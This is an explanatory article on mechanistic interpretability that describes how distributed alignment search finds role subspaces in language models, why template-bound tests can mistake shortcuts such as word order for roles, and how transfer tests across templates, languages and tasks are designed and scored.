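# Transfer of role subspaces in language models across templates, languages, tasks and role types

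## What is a role subspace, and how is one found?

A role subspace is a small set of directions in a language model's internal activations that carries information about who plays which part in a described situation, such as who lent and who borrowed, who pushed and who fell, or who saw an event and who holds a false belief about it. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network does by finding and altering the computations inside it. Researchers can take the part of the activation that lies in this subspace from one sentence, insert it while the model processes another, and change the model's answer as though the two people had swapped roles. Transfer experiments test whether the subspace represents the role itself or only a pattern in the sentences used to find it.

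Researchers developed the tools on variables simpler than roles, such as whether a subject is singular or plural, or which of two characters a story mentions first. Much of the evidence still comes from studies of those variables.

### Roles, fillers and templates

In "Anna lent Ben twenty euros", lender and borrower are roles, and Anna and Ben are their fillers. Anna and Ben swap roles in "Ben lent Anna twenty euros", while "Carl lent Dora twenty euros" has the same roles with new fillers. Roles are grouped into role types. Agent and patient (the one who acts and the one acted on) are thematic roles, lender and borrower are social roles, and believer and observer are epistemic roles, which concern what someone thinks or has seen.

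Experimenters usually generate such sentences from a template, a fixed frame with slots, such as "NAME1 lent NAME2 AMOUNT", rather than collect them from ordinary text. For *CausalGym*, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) turned an older collection of English test sentences into templates because the original test suites had fewer than 50 items each, too few to train and test a method on separate examples. A template also yields pairs of sentences that differ in a single feature. Changing "The author near the senators" to "The authors near the senators" changes the correct verb from "is" to "are" but leaves everything else the same, including the distracting plural noun "senators".

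Stories need the same control. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) wrote four templates in which two characters each fill a container and a question asks what one of them believes a container holds. Lists of 103 characters, 21 objects and 23 states fill the slots. An existing set of richer stories was unsuitable because changing one event often made the rest incoherent. For example, if a gate stays shut, the flood that follows makes no sense. The drawback of templates is that every story from the same one shares its wording and order of events.

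### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a long list of numbers. In Alpaca, a model with seven billion parameters that served in early work on these methods, the list has 4,096 entries. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 32 in Alpaca's case. Each layer adds two things to a token's vector: the output of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a small feed-forward network (MLP), which works on each token separately. With r(ℓ) for the token's vector at layer ℓ, the update is

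r(ℓ+1) = r(ℓ) + Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ).

This running sum is called the residual stream. The model computes its probabilities for the next token from the last token's vector after the final layer. As Arora and colleagues point out, information from the input can reach the output only if it is present in at least one token's residual stream at every layer. So if a model uses the fact that Ben is the borrower, that fact must be in some token's vector at each layer, and an experimenter can look for it there.

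A vector with 4,096 entries is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction in that space is a vector of length one, and how far an activation extends along it is a single number. A subspace of rank k is the set of all linear combinations of k mutually perpendicular directions.

### Swapping a vector, and swapping a part of it

Researchers learn what a vector contributes by replacing it. They run the model on one text, the source input, and record the vector at a chosen layer and token. Then they run the model on another text, the base input, replace the vector at the chosen place with the recorded one, and let the remaining layers continue. This is commonly called activation patching. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, notes that this name also covers replacing the vector with zeros or noise, and that "interchange intervention"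 is the narrower term for replacing it with a vector from another input. An advantage of interchange interventions is that they insert values the model really produces.

In a simple case from Prakash and colleagues, the base story is about David and Carla, but the question asks what Bob believes is in the bottle, so the correct answer is "unknown". In the source story, Bob takes David's place and fills the bottle with beer. When they inserted the source story's vectors for the character's name, the model's answer changed from "unknown" to "beer".

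Such a swap shows where information is but not what it is. The vector at a person's name may carry the name, its place in the story, the role and much else, and patching moves all of it at once. At the last token of the last layer, the swap always succeeds because that vector already determines the next word. To study a role, the experimenter wants to move only the role.

Let b and s be the vectors from the base and the source, and let R be a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular directions of length one. Then Rᵀb is a list of k numbers, the extent of b along each direction, and the subspace swap is

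b′ = b + R(Rᵀs − Rᵀb).

The formula measures both vectors along the k directions, takes the difference, and adds that difference to the base vector.

In a two-dimensional example with a single direction, b = (1, 2), s = (3, −1) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.

- The base extends 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2 along the direction.
- The source extends 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × (−1) = 1.0 along it.
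- The difference is 1.0 − 2.2 = −1.2.
- The new vector is (1, 2) − 1.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.28, 1.04).

The new vector's component along the chosen direction is 0.6 × 0.28 + 0.8 × 1.04 = 1.0, the same as the source's. Its component along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) is still 0.4, as in the base. Patching the whole vector would have produced (3, −1), which would also have changed the perpendicular component to the source's value of −3.0. If the first direction encoded the role and the second the filler, the subspace swap would have changed the people's roles without changing their identities.

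### Distributed alignment search

In a real model, nobody knows the right direction in advance. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) proposed learning it with a method they called distributed alignment search (DAS). The method is called "distributed" because a variable need not have its own neurons.

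Their smallest illustration is a network with two hidden units that computes a logical "and". It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, rotates the pair by 20 degrees, adds the results and answers "true" if the sum exceeds 1.8. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Moving the source's first input into the base should make the answer "true", since both inputs would then be 1. Replacing the base's first hidden unit with the source's gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer is still "false", because the rotation spreads the first input across both hidden units. Rotating the hidden pairs back by 20 degrees, swapping the first coordinate and rotating forward again gives a sum of 1.88, so the answer is "true".

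A search for a role starts with a causal model, which is the hypothesis written as a small program. Suppose the template has two forms, "Anna lent Ben twenty euros" and "Anna borrowed twenty euros from Ben", each followed by "The person in debt is". The program reads the sentence, sets a role variable to "first" or "second" depending on whether the borrower is named first or second, and outputs the name in that position.

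The program then supplies labels for pairs of inputs. In one pair, the base is "Anna lent Ben twenty euros", where the variable is "second" and the answer is "Ben". The source is "Carl borrowed twenty euros from Dora", where the variable is "first" and the answer is "Carl". Running the program on the base with the source's value of the variable gives "Anna". This is the counterfactual label, the answer the language model should give after the swap if the hypothesis is right. If the subspace carried the answer word rather than the variable, the swap would produce "Carl", so the pair can distinguish the two cases.

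Prakash and colleagues used the same design to find where a model represents the order in which a story mentions its drinks. The answer was "coffee" for the base story and "tea" for the source story. When they patched the final token of Llama-3-70B-Instruct at any layer between 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which held the same position in the base story as "tea" did in the source story. After layer 56, the same patch produced "tea". The final token therefore carried a pointer to a drink's position in the middle layers and the word itself in the late layers.

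To train R, the experimenter freezes the language model, starts from random directions, performs the swap on each training pair and compares the model's output with the counterfactual label. The error is the cross-entropy summed over the pairs, which for a single correct token is −log p(label), and gradient descent adjusts R to reduce it. Geiger and colleagues learned a full rotation of the space and swapped some of the rotated coordinates, which takes a lot of computation for long vectors. *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark on separating the attributes of entities such as cities, trains only the k directions that the swap needs. Arora and colleagues trained on 400 examples per task, while *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how a Llama model calculates with months, weekdays and hours, used 3,584 pairs per task. That study drew its pairs only from prompts that the model answers correctly,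 a common precaution because a model that fails at a task offers little behaviour to explain.

Experimenters usually choose the layer, token and rank by trying a range of each and keeping the combination that scores best, because gradient descent does not set them. Layer and rank both affected the result in one of the networks that Geiger and colleagues trained, which had 16 units per layer. The variables were two equality relations between input objects. In the first layer, agreement with the causal model on the training data was 88% when 1 dimension was swapped, 97% with 2 and 100% with 8. In the third layer, it stayed at chance, 50%, regardless of the number of dimensions. Mueller and colleagues used 16 dimensions for the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, but half the width of the residual stream for the answer token, because they reasoned that word identities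 need more dimensions.

Choosing which token to use is complicated because the base and source may differ in length. Arora and colleagues align the two at the last token of each slot. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) pools the vectors when a slot spans several tokens, and treats French "qu'il" as a special case because two slots merge into a single token.

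The last step is to score the subspace on held-out pairs. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interventions after which the language model gives the output that the causal model predicts. If swapping the subspace produces the counterfactual label on 90 of 100 pairs, IIA is 90%. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes the limiting case in which base and source are the same input. The swap then changes nothing, and IIA reduces to agreement between the language model's answers and the causal model's. A high IIA is therefore a stronger result than a high task score, because it also measures how the language model behaves when its internal activations are changed.

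A low score is harder to interpret. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) looked for the carried digit in column addition with 1,024 training pairs and 64 held-out ones. Held-out IIA was 1.6% (one pair) for one version of the model and 12.5% (eight pairs) for another. Scores on the pairs used for tuning were about as low, so the search had found little even there. Mueller and colleagues also got weak results for a carry variable. They leave open whether the models have no such variable or store it in a form that no linear subspace captures.

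*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) gives a good reason to use a rotation rather than a more flexible map, and so to accept the restriction to linear subspaces. In its experiments, sufficiently complex non-linear maps reached near-perfect agreement with the causal model even in networks that could not do the task. At that point the score reflects the map more than the network.

### Learning the rank, or choosing among fixed directions

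Ordinary DAS needs a separate run for every rank the experimenter wants to try. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) removed that search in *Interpretability at Scale* with a variant called Boundless DAS. It learns a full rotation together with a soft boundary that sets how many of the rotated coordinates are swapped. At first, a coordinate near the boundary can be partly swapped. The boundary sharpens during training, and at evaluation every coordinate is either fully swapped or left unchanged.

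They tried it on Alpaca, which was instructed to say yes only if an amount lay between two prices. The variables were whether the amount was above the lower price and whether it was below the upper one. In successful runs, each variable needed 5–10% of the space, or about 200 to 400 of Alpaca's 4,096 dimensions. The variant is still in use. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), for example, describes it alongside ordinary DAS as a way to avoid searching over ranks by hand.

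Another family of methods fixes the directions first and learns only which of them to swap. Prakash and colleagues recorded activations from 500 samples and computed their singular vectors, the perpendicular directions along which those activations are largest. They then trained a mask with one number between 0 and 1 for each direction, using a penalty that favours small selections, and rounded the numbers to 0 or 1 at the end. The swap follows the formula already given, with the selected singular vectors as the columns of R. A mask has far fewer numbers to fit than a rotation, and 80 training examples were enough. But it can only select from the singular vectors, so if the role lies at an angle between two of them, the mask has to include both or miss part of the role.

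Mueller and colleagues compared these approaches and found DAS the strongest overall. For the position of the right answer in multiple-choice questions, DAS averaged an IIA of 77% across the layers of Llama-3.1 8B, compared with 66% for a mask over individual neurons and 46% for patching the whole vector. They did not find this ranking surprising, since only DAS uses the causal model to shape its directions.

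### The odds measure

Linguistic studies often use a graded score. IIA counts an intervention as a success or a failure, but a swap may shift the probabilities strongly without quite overturning the answer. Arora and colleagues therefore compute a log odds-ratio. Write y_b for the continuation that fits the base and y_s for the one that fits the source, p for the model's probability before the swap and p* for its probability after it:

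log [ p(y_b) / p(y_s) × p*(y_s) / p*(y_b) ],

where all the probabilities are for the base input. Zero means no effect, and larger values mean a larger shift toward the source's continuation. Suppose the model gives "is" 0.9 and "are" 0.1, and after the swap 0.6 and 0.4. The ratio is 9 × 0.67 = 6 and its natural logarithm about 1.8. IIA would record a plain failure, because "is" is still ahead.

On the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the measure averaged 9.95 over 29 grammatical tasks for a single direction found by DAS, 3.42 for directions from a linear probe (a classifier trained to predict the feature from the activation), and 0.01 for a random direction. Unlike IIA, the measure has no upper limit, so a value means little without such comparisons.

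### Why a held-out pair from the same template is a weak test

Most of these studies report scores on examples held out from training, which guards against finding a subspace that fits only particular names or sentences. But in *CausalGym*, as is common, the held-out examples use the same templates as the training examples, with different words in the slots.

DAS can succeed under those conditions even when it is trained on arbitrary words. Arora and colleagues replaced sensible continuations such as "he" and "she" with "dog" and "give", trained DAS again, and found that it did well on these too. After they subtracted its performance on the arbitrary words, its score for the 6.9-billion-parameter model fell to 2.48, below the linear probe's 3.79.

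Wu and colleagues applied Boundless DAS to a language model with random, untrained weights, which could not do the price task. The best IIA they found was 69%, barely above the 66% that comes from always giving the more common answer. When they changed the inputs and instructions, the score dropped to 0%, which is clearer evidence than the original score that the result was spurious.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) explains that an interchange test checks a hypothesis only under a specified family of interventions, and establishes a regularity only across the input pairs the experimenter supplied.

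In the lending template, the first person is the borrower exactly when the verb is "borrowed". A subspace that encoded only the verb would therefore give the predicted answer on every training pair and every held-out pair, even with unfamiliar names. The verb is a shortcut, a feature that coincides with the role inside the template but not elsewhere. To find out whether R encodes the role or only the verb, an experimenter has to test R, unchanged, on sentences such as "Ben owes Anna twenty euros", where the borrower comes first and the verb is neither "lent" nor "borrowed".

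## How can a subspace work on one template without representing the role?

A lending template that uses only the verb "lent" removes the verb as a shortcut, but it ties the role to word order instead.

Suppose every item in the template reads "NAME1 lent NAME2 OBJECT" and ends with "The lender is" or "The borrower is". The base is "Maya lent Omar a drill. The borrower is", and its answer is Omar. Under the role hypothesis, the last token carries the requested role, and later layers look up the person who fills it. A source such as "Carl lent Dora a ladder. The lender is" supplies the value "lender", so after the swap the model should answer Maya, the lender in the base.

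A model could solve the same items with an order pointer, a variable whose only values are "first person named" and "second person named". Prakash and colleagues found such a pointer for the drinks in their stories and call it an ordering ID. Since the template always names the lender first, the source's pointer is "first", and swapping the pointer also produces Maya. The role and order hypotheses give the same labels for every pair in the template, so DAS trained on those labels may find either variable, and the held-out IIA cannot show which.

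### A source from another template

In "Ravi borrowed a saw from Lena. The lender is", the answer is Lena, who is named second. If the subspace carries the queried role, swapping it into the base still produces Maya. If it carries the order pointer, which is now "second", the swap produces Omar. If it carries the answer word itself, the swap produces Lena.

The model also answers Omar without any swap, so this source alone cannot distinguish an order pointer from a subspace that has no effect. Asking for the borrower in the same source sentence distinguishes the two. The table gives the answer each hypothesis predicts for the base about Maya and Omar.

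| What the subspace carries | Source: "Carl lent Dora a ladder. The lender is" | Source: "Ravi borrowed a saw from Lena. The borrower is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queried role | Maya | Maya | Omar |
| Order pointer | Maya | Omar | Maya |
| Answer word | Carl | Lena | Ravi |
| Nothing the model uses | Omar | Omar | Omar |

Using "borrowed" sentences for both the base and the source would not separate order from role. Take "Ravi borrowed a saw from Lena. The lender is" as the base and "Noor borrowed a tent from Ivan. The borrower is" as the source. Changing the queried role to "borrower" gives Ravi, and changing the order pointer to "first" also gives Ravi. An order subspace could therefore score 100% on pairs of "lent" sentences and 100% on pairs of "borrowed" sentences. Only a pair with one "lent" sentence and one "borrowed" sentence separates order from role.

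Other features also coincide with the role in the "lent" template. Each source below separates one of these features from the role. A subspace that represents the role should still give Maya.

| Shortcut | Why it fits the "lent" template | Source that separates it from the role |
|---|---|---|
| Order of mention | The lender always comes first | "Ravi borrowed a saw from Lena. The lender is" |
| Grammatical subject | The lender is always the subject | "From Lena, Ravi borrowed a saw. The lender is" |
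| Recency | The borrower is always the last person named | "Ravi lent Lena a saw. Ravi went home. The lender is" |
| Question word | The questions use only "lender" and "borrower" | "Ravi lent Lena a saw. The person who should get it back is" |

One new template rarely removes all the other cues that coincide with the role. In the ordinary "borrowed" sentence, the subject still comes first, so a subspace for grammatical subject and one for order of mention behave alike. The question word "lender" also appears in both templates, so a subspace that encoded only that word would pass the test that a subspace for order of mention fails. Similarly, in arithmetic, a subspace could represent either a number or the digit the model is about to print.

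### Three rival explanations for a pronoun

Fillers can supply a shortcut too. If a template draws its lenders from banks and its borrowers from students, a model can guess the borrower without reading the verb. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* tested a shortcut of this kind against two other explanations, but the variable was a person's pronoun rather than a participant role.

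In one item, a technician thought that "they had been having a bad day", and a customer felt energetic because "she had slept deeply". The model must then choose the pronoun in "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair". The correct answer is "they". The researchers considered three mechanisms:

- Binding retrieves the pronoun that the text attached to the technician, "they".
- Recency repeats the last pronoun in the text, "she".
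- Stereotype uses the pronoun that the model prefers for technicians when it has no context, "he".

Adding a second person, the customer, makes the task much harder. Accuracy fell from 83% to 51% for Llama-3.1 8B and from 94% to 80% for Gemma-2 9B.

The researchers built three datasets of 14,400 items each. In each set, two mechanisms give the same answer for the source and the third gives a different one. In the set that isolates stereotype, for example, the source has a technician who uses "she" and no customer, so binding and recency both give "she" while stereotype gives "he". Recency is harder to isolate this way. In the printed example from its set, the only pronoun in the source is "he", but the researchers list recency's answer as "she", the last pronoun in the base. Based on the source alone, recency would give "he", as the other two mechanisms do.

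The team then trained Boundless DAS on six models. Training a new subspace for each mechanism on each dataset barely distinguished the mechanisms, because the scores were high throughout. In Qwen2.5 7B, all nine combinations reached an IIA between 82% and 100%. Freezing one learned rotation per mechanism and testing it on all three datasets was more informative. The table shows IIA in per cent, in the order binding / stereotype / recency.

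| Model | Set that isolates recency | Set that isolates binding | Set that isolates stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 55 / 59 / 68 | 55 / 60 / 49 | 65 / 60 / 32 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 47 / 63 / 89 | 36 / 50 / 83 | 33 / 40 / 13 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 35 / 34 / 74 | 30 / 33 / 53 | 63 / 68 / 57 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 54 / 54 / 73 | 56 / 61 / 75 | 80 / 82 / 58 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 26 / 14 / 99 | 51 / 70 / 12 | 44 / 70 / 0 |
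| Qwen2.5 7B | 32 / 39 / 90 | 34 / 37 / 78 | 94 / 81 / 53 |

The recency rotation scored highest in all six models on the set designed for it, and it often scored high where the other two scored low. The scores of the binding and stereotype rotations tended to rise and fall together. The researchers conclude that recency has a distinct subspace, while binding and stereotype behave like one overlapping subspace.

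The results for binding are weaker than that summary suggests. On the set built to isolate binding, the binding rotation did not score highest in any model. In Qwen it scored 34%, about chance for three pronouns, although a newly trained binding subspace had reached 93% on the same set. The stereotype results also have a weakness, at least in the smallest model, OLMo-2 1B. It preferred "he" for all 60 occupations, so its stereotype variable never changed value, and a general preference for "he" would explain the same answers.

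The researchers also asked how the mechanisms combine. They fitted a small model that adds a weight to a pronoun's score for each mechanism that favours it, and compared its probabilities with those of ten language models. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the full combination scored between 0.915 and 0.995. Removing recency and stereotype together usually lowered the score most, from 0.915 to 0.700 for Qwen2.5 7B. Removing binding made little difference, and raised the score for OLMo-2 13B from 0.953 to 0.975. But high scores are easy to reach on this scale, since binding alone still scored above 0.86 in nine of the ten models.

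Attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens, may explain the overlap. In one study, a small group of heads in several models seemed to copy the occupation and its pronoun as a unit. Switching off 11 of them in OLMo-2 1B cut accuracy from 94% to 16%, while switching off 11 random heads lowered it by 7 points. The researchers suggest that binding and stereotype share this route because both link a pronoun to an occupation, and that recency uses a different route that copies the pronoun itself. In Qwen2.5 7B, switching off a single head on that second route raised accuracy from 46% to 90%, which suggests that the two routes compete.

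These results all come from English template sentences with at most one extra person, but the frozen rotations showed an overlap that was not visible with the separately trained ones.

### Can a swap create the variable it seems to find?

Apart from the question of which variable a subspace carries, critics of the method have raised the more basic concern that a swap may change the answer through a route the model does not normally use.

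Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrated the problem with a network of three hidden units. An input x produces the hidden vector (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The output always equals x, and only the third unit transmits it. The first unit is disconnected, because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant: it is always 0, although changing it would change the output.

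Take x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, and swap along the direction halfway between the first two units, (0.71, 0.71, 0):

- The base vector (1, 0, 1) extends about 0.71 along the direction, and the source vector (5, 0, 5) about 3.54.
- Adding the difference of 2.83 along that direction changes the base vector to (3, 2, 1).
- The output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

Swapping the third unit, which actually transmits the input, also gives 5. Swapping along the misleading direction works because the disconnected unit's value differs between the inputs, and the swap writes part of that difference into the dormant unit.

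Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The answer, Mary, is the recipient, but the variable they sought was order of mention, or whether the repeated name came first or second. They used DAS to find one direction in the residual stream and another in the internal activations of a feed-forward layer, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. At least three quarters of the dimensions in those activations are disconnected, because the layer compresses 3,072 numbers into 768 before adding its output to the residual stream.

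They measured how much a swap reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. A reduction of 0% means no change, and anything above 100% means the preference reversed on average.

| What they swapped | Reduction in preference | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the feed-forward layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
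| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Makelov and colleagues found that replacing the whole feed-forward activation did nothing useful, while replacing one direction within it had a sizeable effect. Most of that effect vanished when they removed the direction's disconnected part, and they called this an interpretability illusion. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect after the same removal, and they judged it faithful to the model's computation.

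Several developers of DAS objected to the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) applied the test of removing the disconnected part to the toy network's third unit, which transmits the input. For a swap between x = 1 and x = 5, the output fell from 5 to 1.8, so the test rejected a correct explanation. That result depends on leaving the remaining component at its reduced length. The component is parallel to the output weights (0, 2, 1), and a swap along it gives 5 again if it is rescaled to length one. The misleading direction also passes after rescaling, so we cannot tell from the toy network whether the test works.

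Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the GPT-2 result. The model solved 91.6% of the items, so an IIA of 4.2% looks like a failure to find any structure. They also showed how the preference measure can mislead. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, this counts as a reduction of about 50%, even though the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components usually contribute to one signal, so a component that shifts half the preference matters even if it cannot change the answer alone.

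In their reply, Wu and colleagues also criticised a second experiment, on facts such as the city where a landmark stands. Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues pointed out that this tests only a trivial causal model that returns the source's answer. This model corresponds to the answer-word row in the lending table, where the swap produces Lena.

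When Wu and colleagues repeated the search for order of mention, their scores were similar to the first group's, at 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the feed-forward layer. So the two groups disagreed mainly about how to interpret the weak feed-forward result, and both treated the residual stream as the better place to search.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a study of how training objectives inflate the effects of learned swaps, revisits the residual-stream figures. Swapping the single learned direction reduced the preference by 140.7%, more than the 123.6% from replacing the entire vector. A strong effect in the residual stream therefore does not guarantee that the swap works through the model's usual computation.

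### What a linear map rules out

DAS keeps to linear subspaces partly because non-linear maps score near-perfectly even on networks that cannot do the task. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, which reports these scores, also proves that unrestricted maps can perfectly match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for it. The main conditions are that every input leaves a distinct vector at each layer and that, for every required output, each layer has some vector that produces it. The other conditions are mild, such as a countable set of inputs. Under these conditions, an unrestricted map can in effect look up a suitable vector for each combination of base and source.

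The researchers tested this on the same kind of sentence about two names, again with order of mention as the variable. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, a sufficiently complex map scored almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model began to learn the task around step 3,000. A linear map's score followed the model's progress much more closely and was nearly perfect only at the end of training.

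That comparison favours linear maps, but the researchers say they cannot turn it into a formal argument. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so it may have learned part of the solution itself. They also found that a map trained with one set of names scored poorly on a set with no names in common. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that a map learned from limited data will work on new inputs.

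Linearity does not exclude the shortcuts in the lending example, because a linear subspace can encode "first or second" as easily as "lender or borrower". It also does not exclude accidental links between directions that the model uses for different purposes. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes such a link with a deliberately false grammar rule, in which "the man next to the counter" takes "is" and "the woman next to the counter" takes "are". No competent model follows this rule. But suppose that one direction in a model's activations distinguishes "man" from "woman" and another controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A swap along a direction between these two would make the difference in gender change the verb, as though the model followed the rule.

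This structure resembles the dormant-unit example, except that the direction that controls the verb is active in ordinary use, so checking for dormant directions would not reveal the problem. Sutter and colleagues found parasite features with DAS in two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They used linear maps slightly more flexible than the rotations of standard DAS, but they argue that rotations are vulnerable too. They conclude that a high score under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

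In the lending template, a subspace might combine a direction for the question word "lender" with one that pushes the answer toward the first name. It would pass on every "lent" pair, because those sentences name the lender first. It would fail with the base "Ravi borrowed a saw from Lena. The borrower is" and the source "Maya lent Omar a drill. The lender is". Swapping the role should produce "Lena", but this subspace would push the answer toward "Ravi".

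Some recent studies include such checks. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) used DAS to study how models keep track of beliefs and other perspectives. It kept to linear subspaces, counted only the effect above a random-subspace control and a leakage baseline, and tested transfer to other types of context.

### Activations the model would not produce

Swapping part of one vector into another may produce a combination that no ordinary sentence would. Suppose that all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1, with (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre.

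In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) measured this effect for three common methods, including Boundless DAS in the Alpaca price task. For all three, the altered activations differed from natural ones by more than natural samples differed from each other. That alone does not invalidate a result, because the output is unaffected if the difference lies in directions that later layers do not use.

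The displacement matters when it activates something that is normally inactive. Grant and colleagues built a small network that assigns an input to class A when the total from its three hidden units is positive. The third unit adds the first two input values, subtracts the last two, and outputs zero if the result is negative. It outputs zero for all four natural examples: (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) in class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) in class B.

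To turn B into A, they added the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first example of B became (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third unit now output 0.5 and the other two output zero. The network answered A, as predicted, but only through a unit that never takes part in recognising a natural A.

Such displacement may also affect transfer. In a synthetic task, Grant and colleagues divided ten classes into two groups, learned a subspace on one group and tested it on the other. The further the swapped activations were from natural ones during training, the lower the IIA on the new group, and this distance accounted for 73% of the variance. The problem would have been hard to detect from scores on the training task. In a related comparison, standard DAS scored 99.7% with a distance of 0.032, while a version trained to keep swapped activations close to natural ones scored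 99.9% with a distance of 0.007. The second version also transferred better.

These transfer results come from a small artificial network, and Grant and colleagues caution that a silent pathway may still become active when the distance is reduced. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that in DAS, the change a swap makes along one direction is never longer than the full difference between source and base, so it can stay within the normal range of sizes and still activate an unusual pathway.

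### More than one subspace can pass

Several explanations may fit the results even when the score is perfect on every available pair. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The researchers tested two algorithms for this function and looked for groups of units that matched the intermediate steps. They found 159 distinct matches with an IIA of 100%, including matches for both algorithms.

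The median number of perfect matches grew from 8 to about 3,700 as the width of the hidden layers rose from two units to five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, though the decline levelled off after four functions.

Méloux and colleagues searched over groups of units in toy networks, so their counts do not carry over to subspaces in a language model. They also leave open whether an explanation needs to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model's answers can use any explanation that lets them do so. The claim that a model represents a role requires more, because it specifies which variable the model uses. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement under interventions does not by itself establish where the network represents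 each variable.

A language model might well represent both the queried role and an order pointer, in different directions. Swapping either direction would change the answer from Omar to Maya on every "lent" pair, and so might swapping a direction that mixes the two. DAS returns whichever of these directions gradient descent reaches. With the source "Ravi borrowed a saw from Lena. The lender is", swapping the role direction gives Maya, swapping the pointer direction gives Omar, and swapping the mixed direction could give either.

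## How is a transfer test designed and scored?

A transfer test applies a subspace learned in one condition to another condition, which can be a different template, construction, language, task or role type. The experimenter learns one subspace in each condition and tests it in every condition, keeping the subspace, its layer and its token position fixed. The results form a square matrix with a row for each training condition and a column for each test condition. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, each cell holds the log odds-ratio for a subspace trained on one language and tested on another, and there is a separate matrix for every model, construction and token position.

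Here is an invented matrix for two lending templates. Each entry is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer, and a random subspace scores 0.30 in both columns.

| Trained on | Tested on "lent" | Tested on "borrowed" |
|---|---|---|
| "lent" | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| "borrowed" | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The diagonal cells of the matrix show each subspace's effect in its own condition, and the other cells show transfer, which is its effect in the other conditions. Transfer from one condition to another can differ from transfer in the reverse direction, so a test has to measure both.

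The layer and rank should be chosen before anyone looks at the transfer scores. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* took its layer for the Qwen model from a scan that preceded the transfer tests. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) compared how a model represents numbers in four conditions: addition and subtraction, each as text and as an image. They used rank 22 because it was the smallest of three ranks that kept at least 90% of the rank-32 score in every condition. They also trained each subspace from three random starting points and averaged over the nine pairings. For one pair of conditions, the normalised transfer ranged from about 0.25 to 0.36 across those pairings, so a single run could mislead.

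Some studies train at every layer and report the highest score. This selects the layer using the test results, which favours cells with noisy scores, so the layer for the controls needs to be selected the same way.

### Reuse and cross-condition swaps

"Transfer" can refer to two tests. In reuse, which Juan and colleagues measured, the base and the source both come from the test condition, and only the directions come from the training condition. In a cross-condition swap, the source comes from one condition and the base from the other.

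Suppose that a subspace learned on "lent" sentences has a single direction. At the end of the question, the activation extends +1 along it when the question is about the lender and −1 when it is about the borrower. In "borrowed" sentences, the same direction might behave in any of these ways:

- The values are again +1 for the lender and −1 for the borrower, as they would be if the direction encoded the role.
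- The values are reversed, as they would be for an order pointer, because the lender now comes second.
- The values are +4 for the lender and +2 for the borrower, because the new template adds 3 to both and later layers allow for the shift.

Reuse succeeds in all three cases because it replaces one normal value for "borrowed" sentences with the other. A swap from "lent" into "borrowed" is reliable only in the first case. With reversed values, the swap gives the wrong person every time. With shifted values, both +1 and −1 are below the normal range for "borrowed" sentences, so the model would probably name the borrower whichever role the source asked about.

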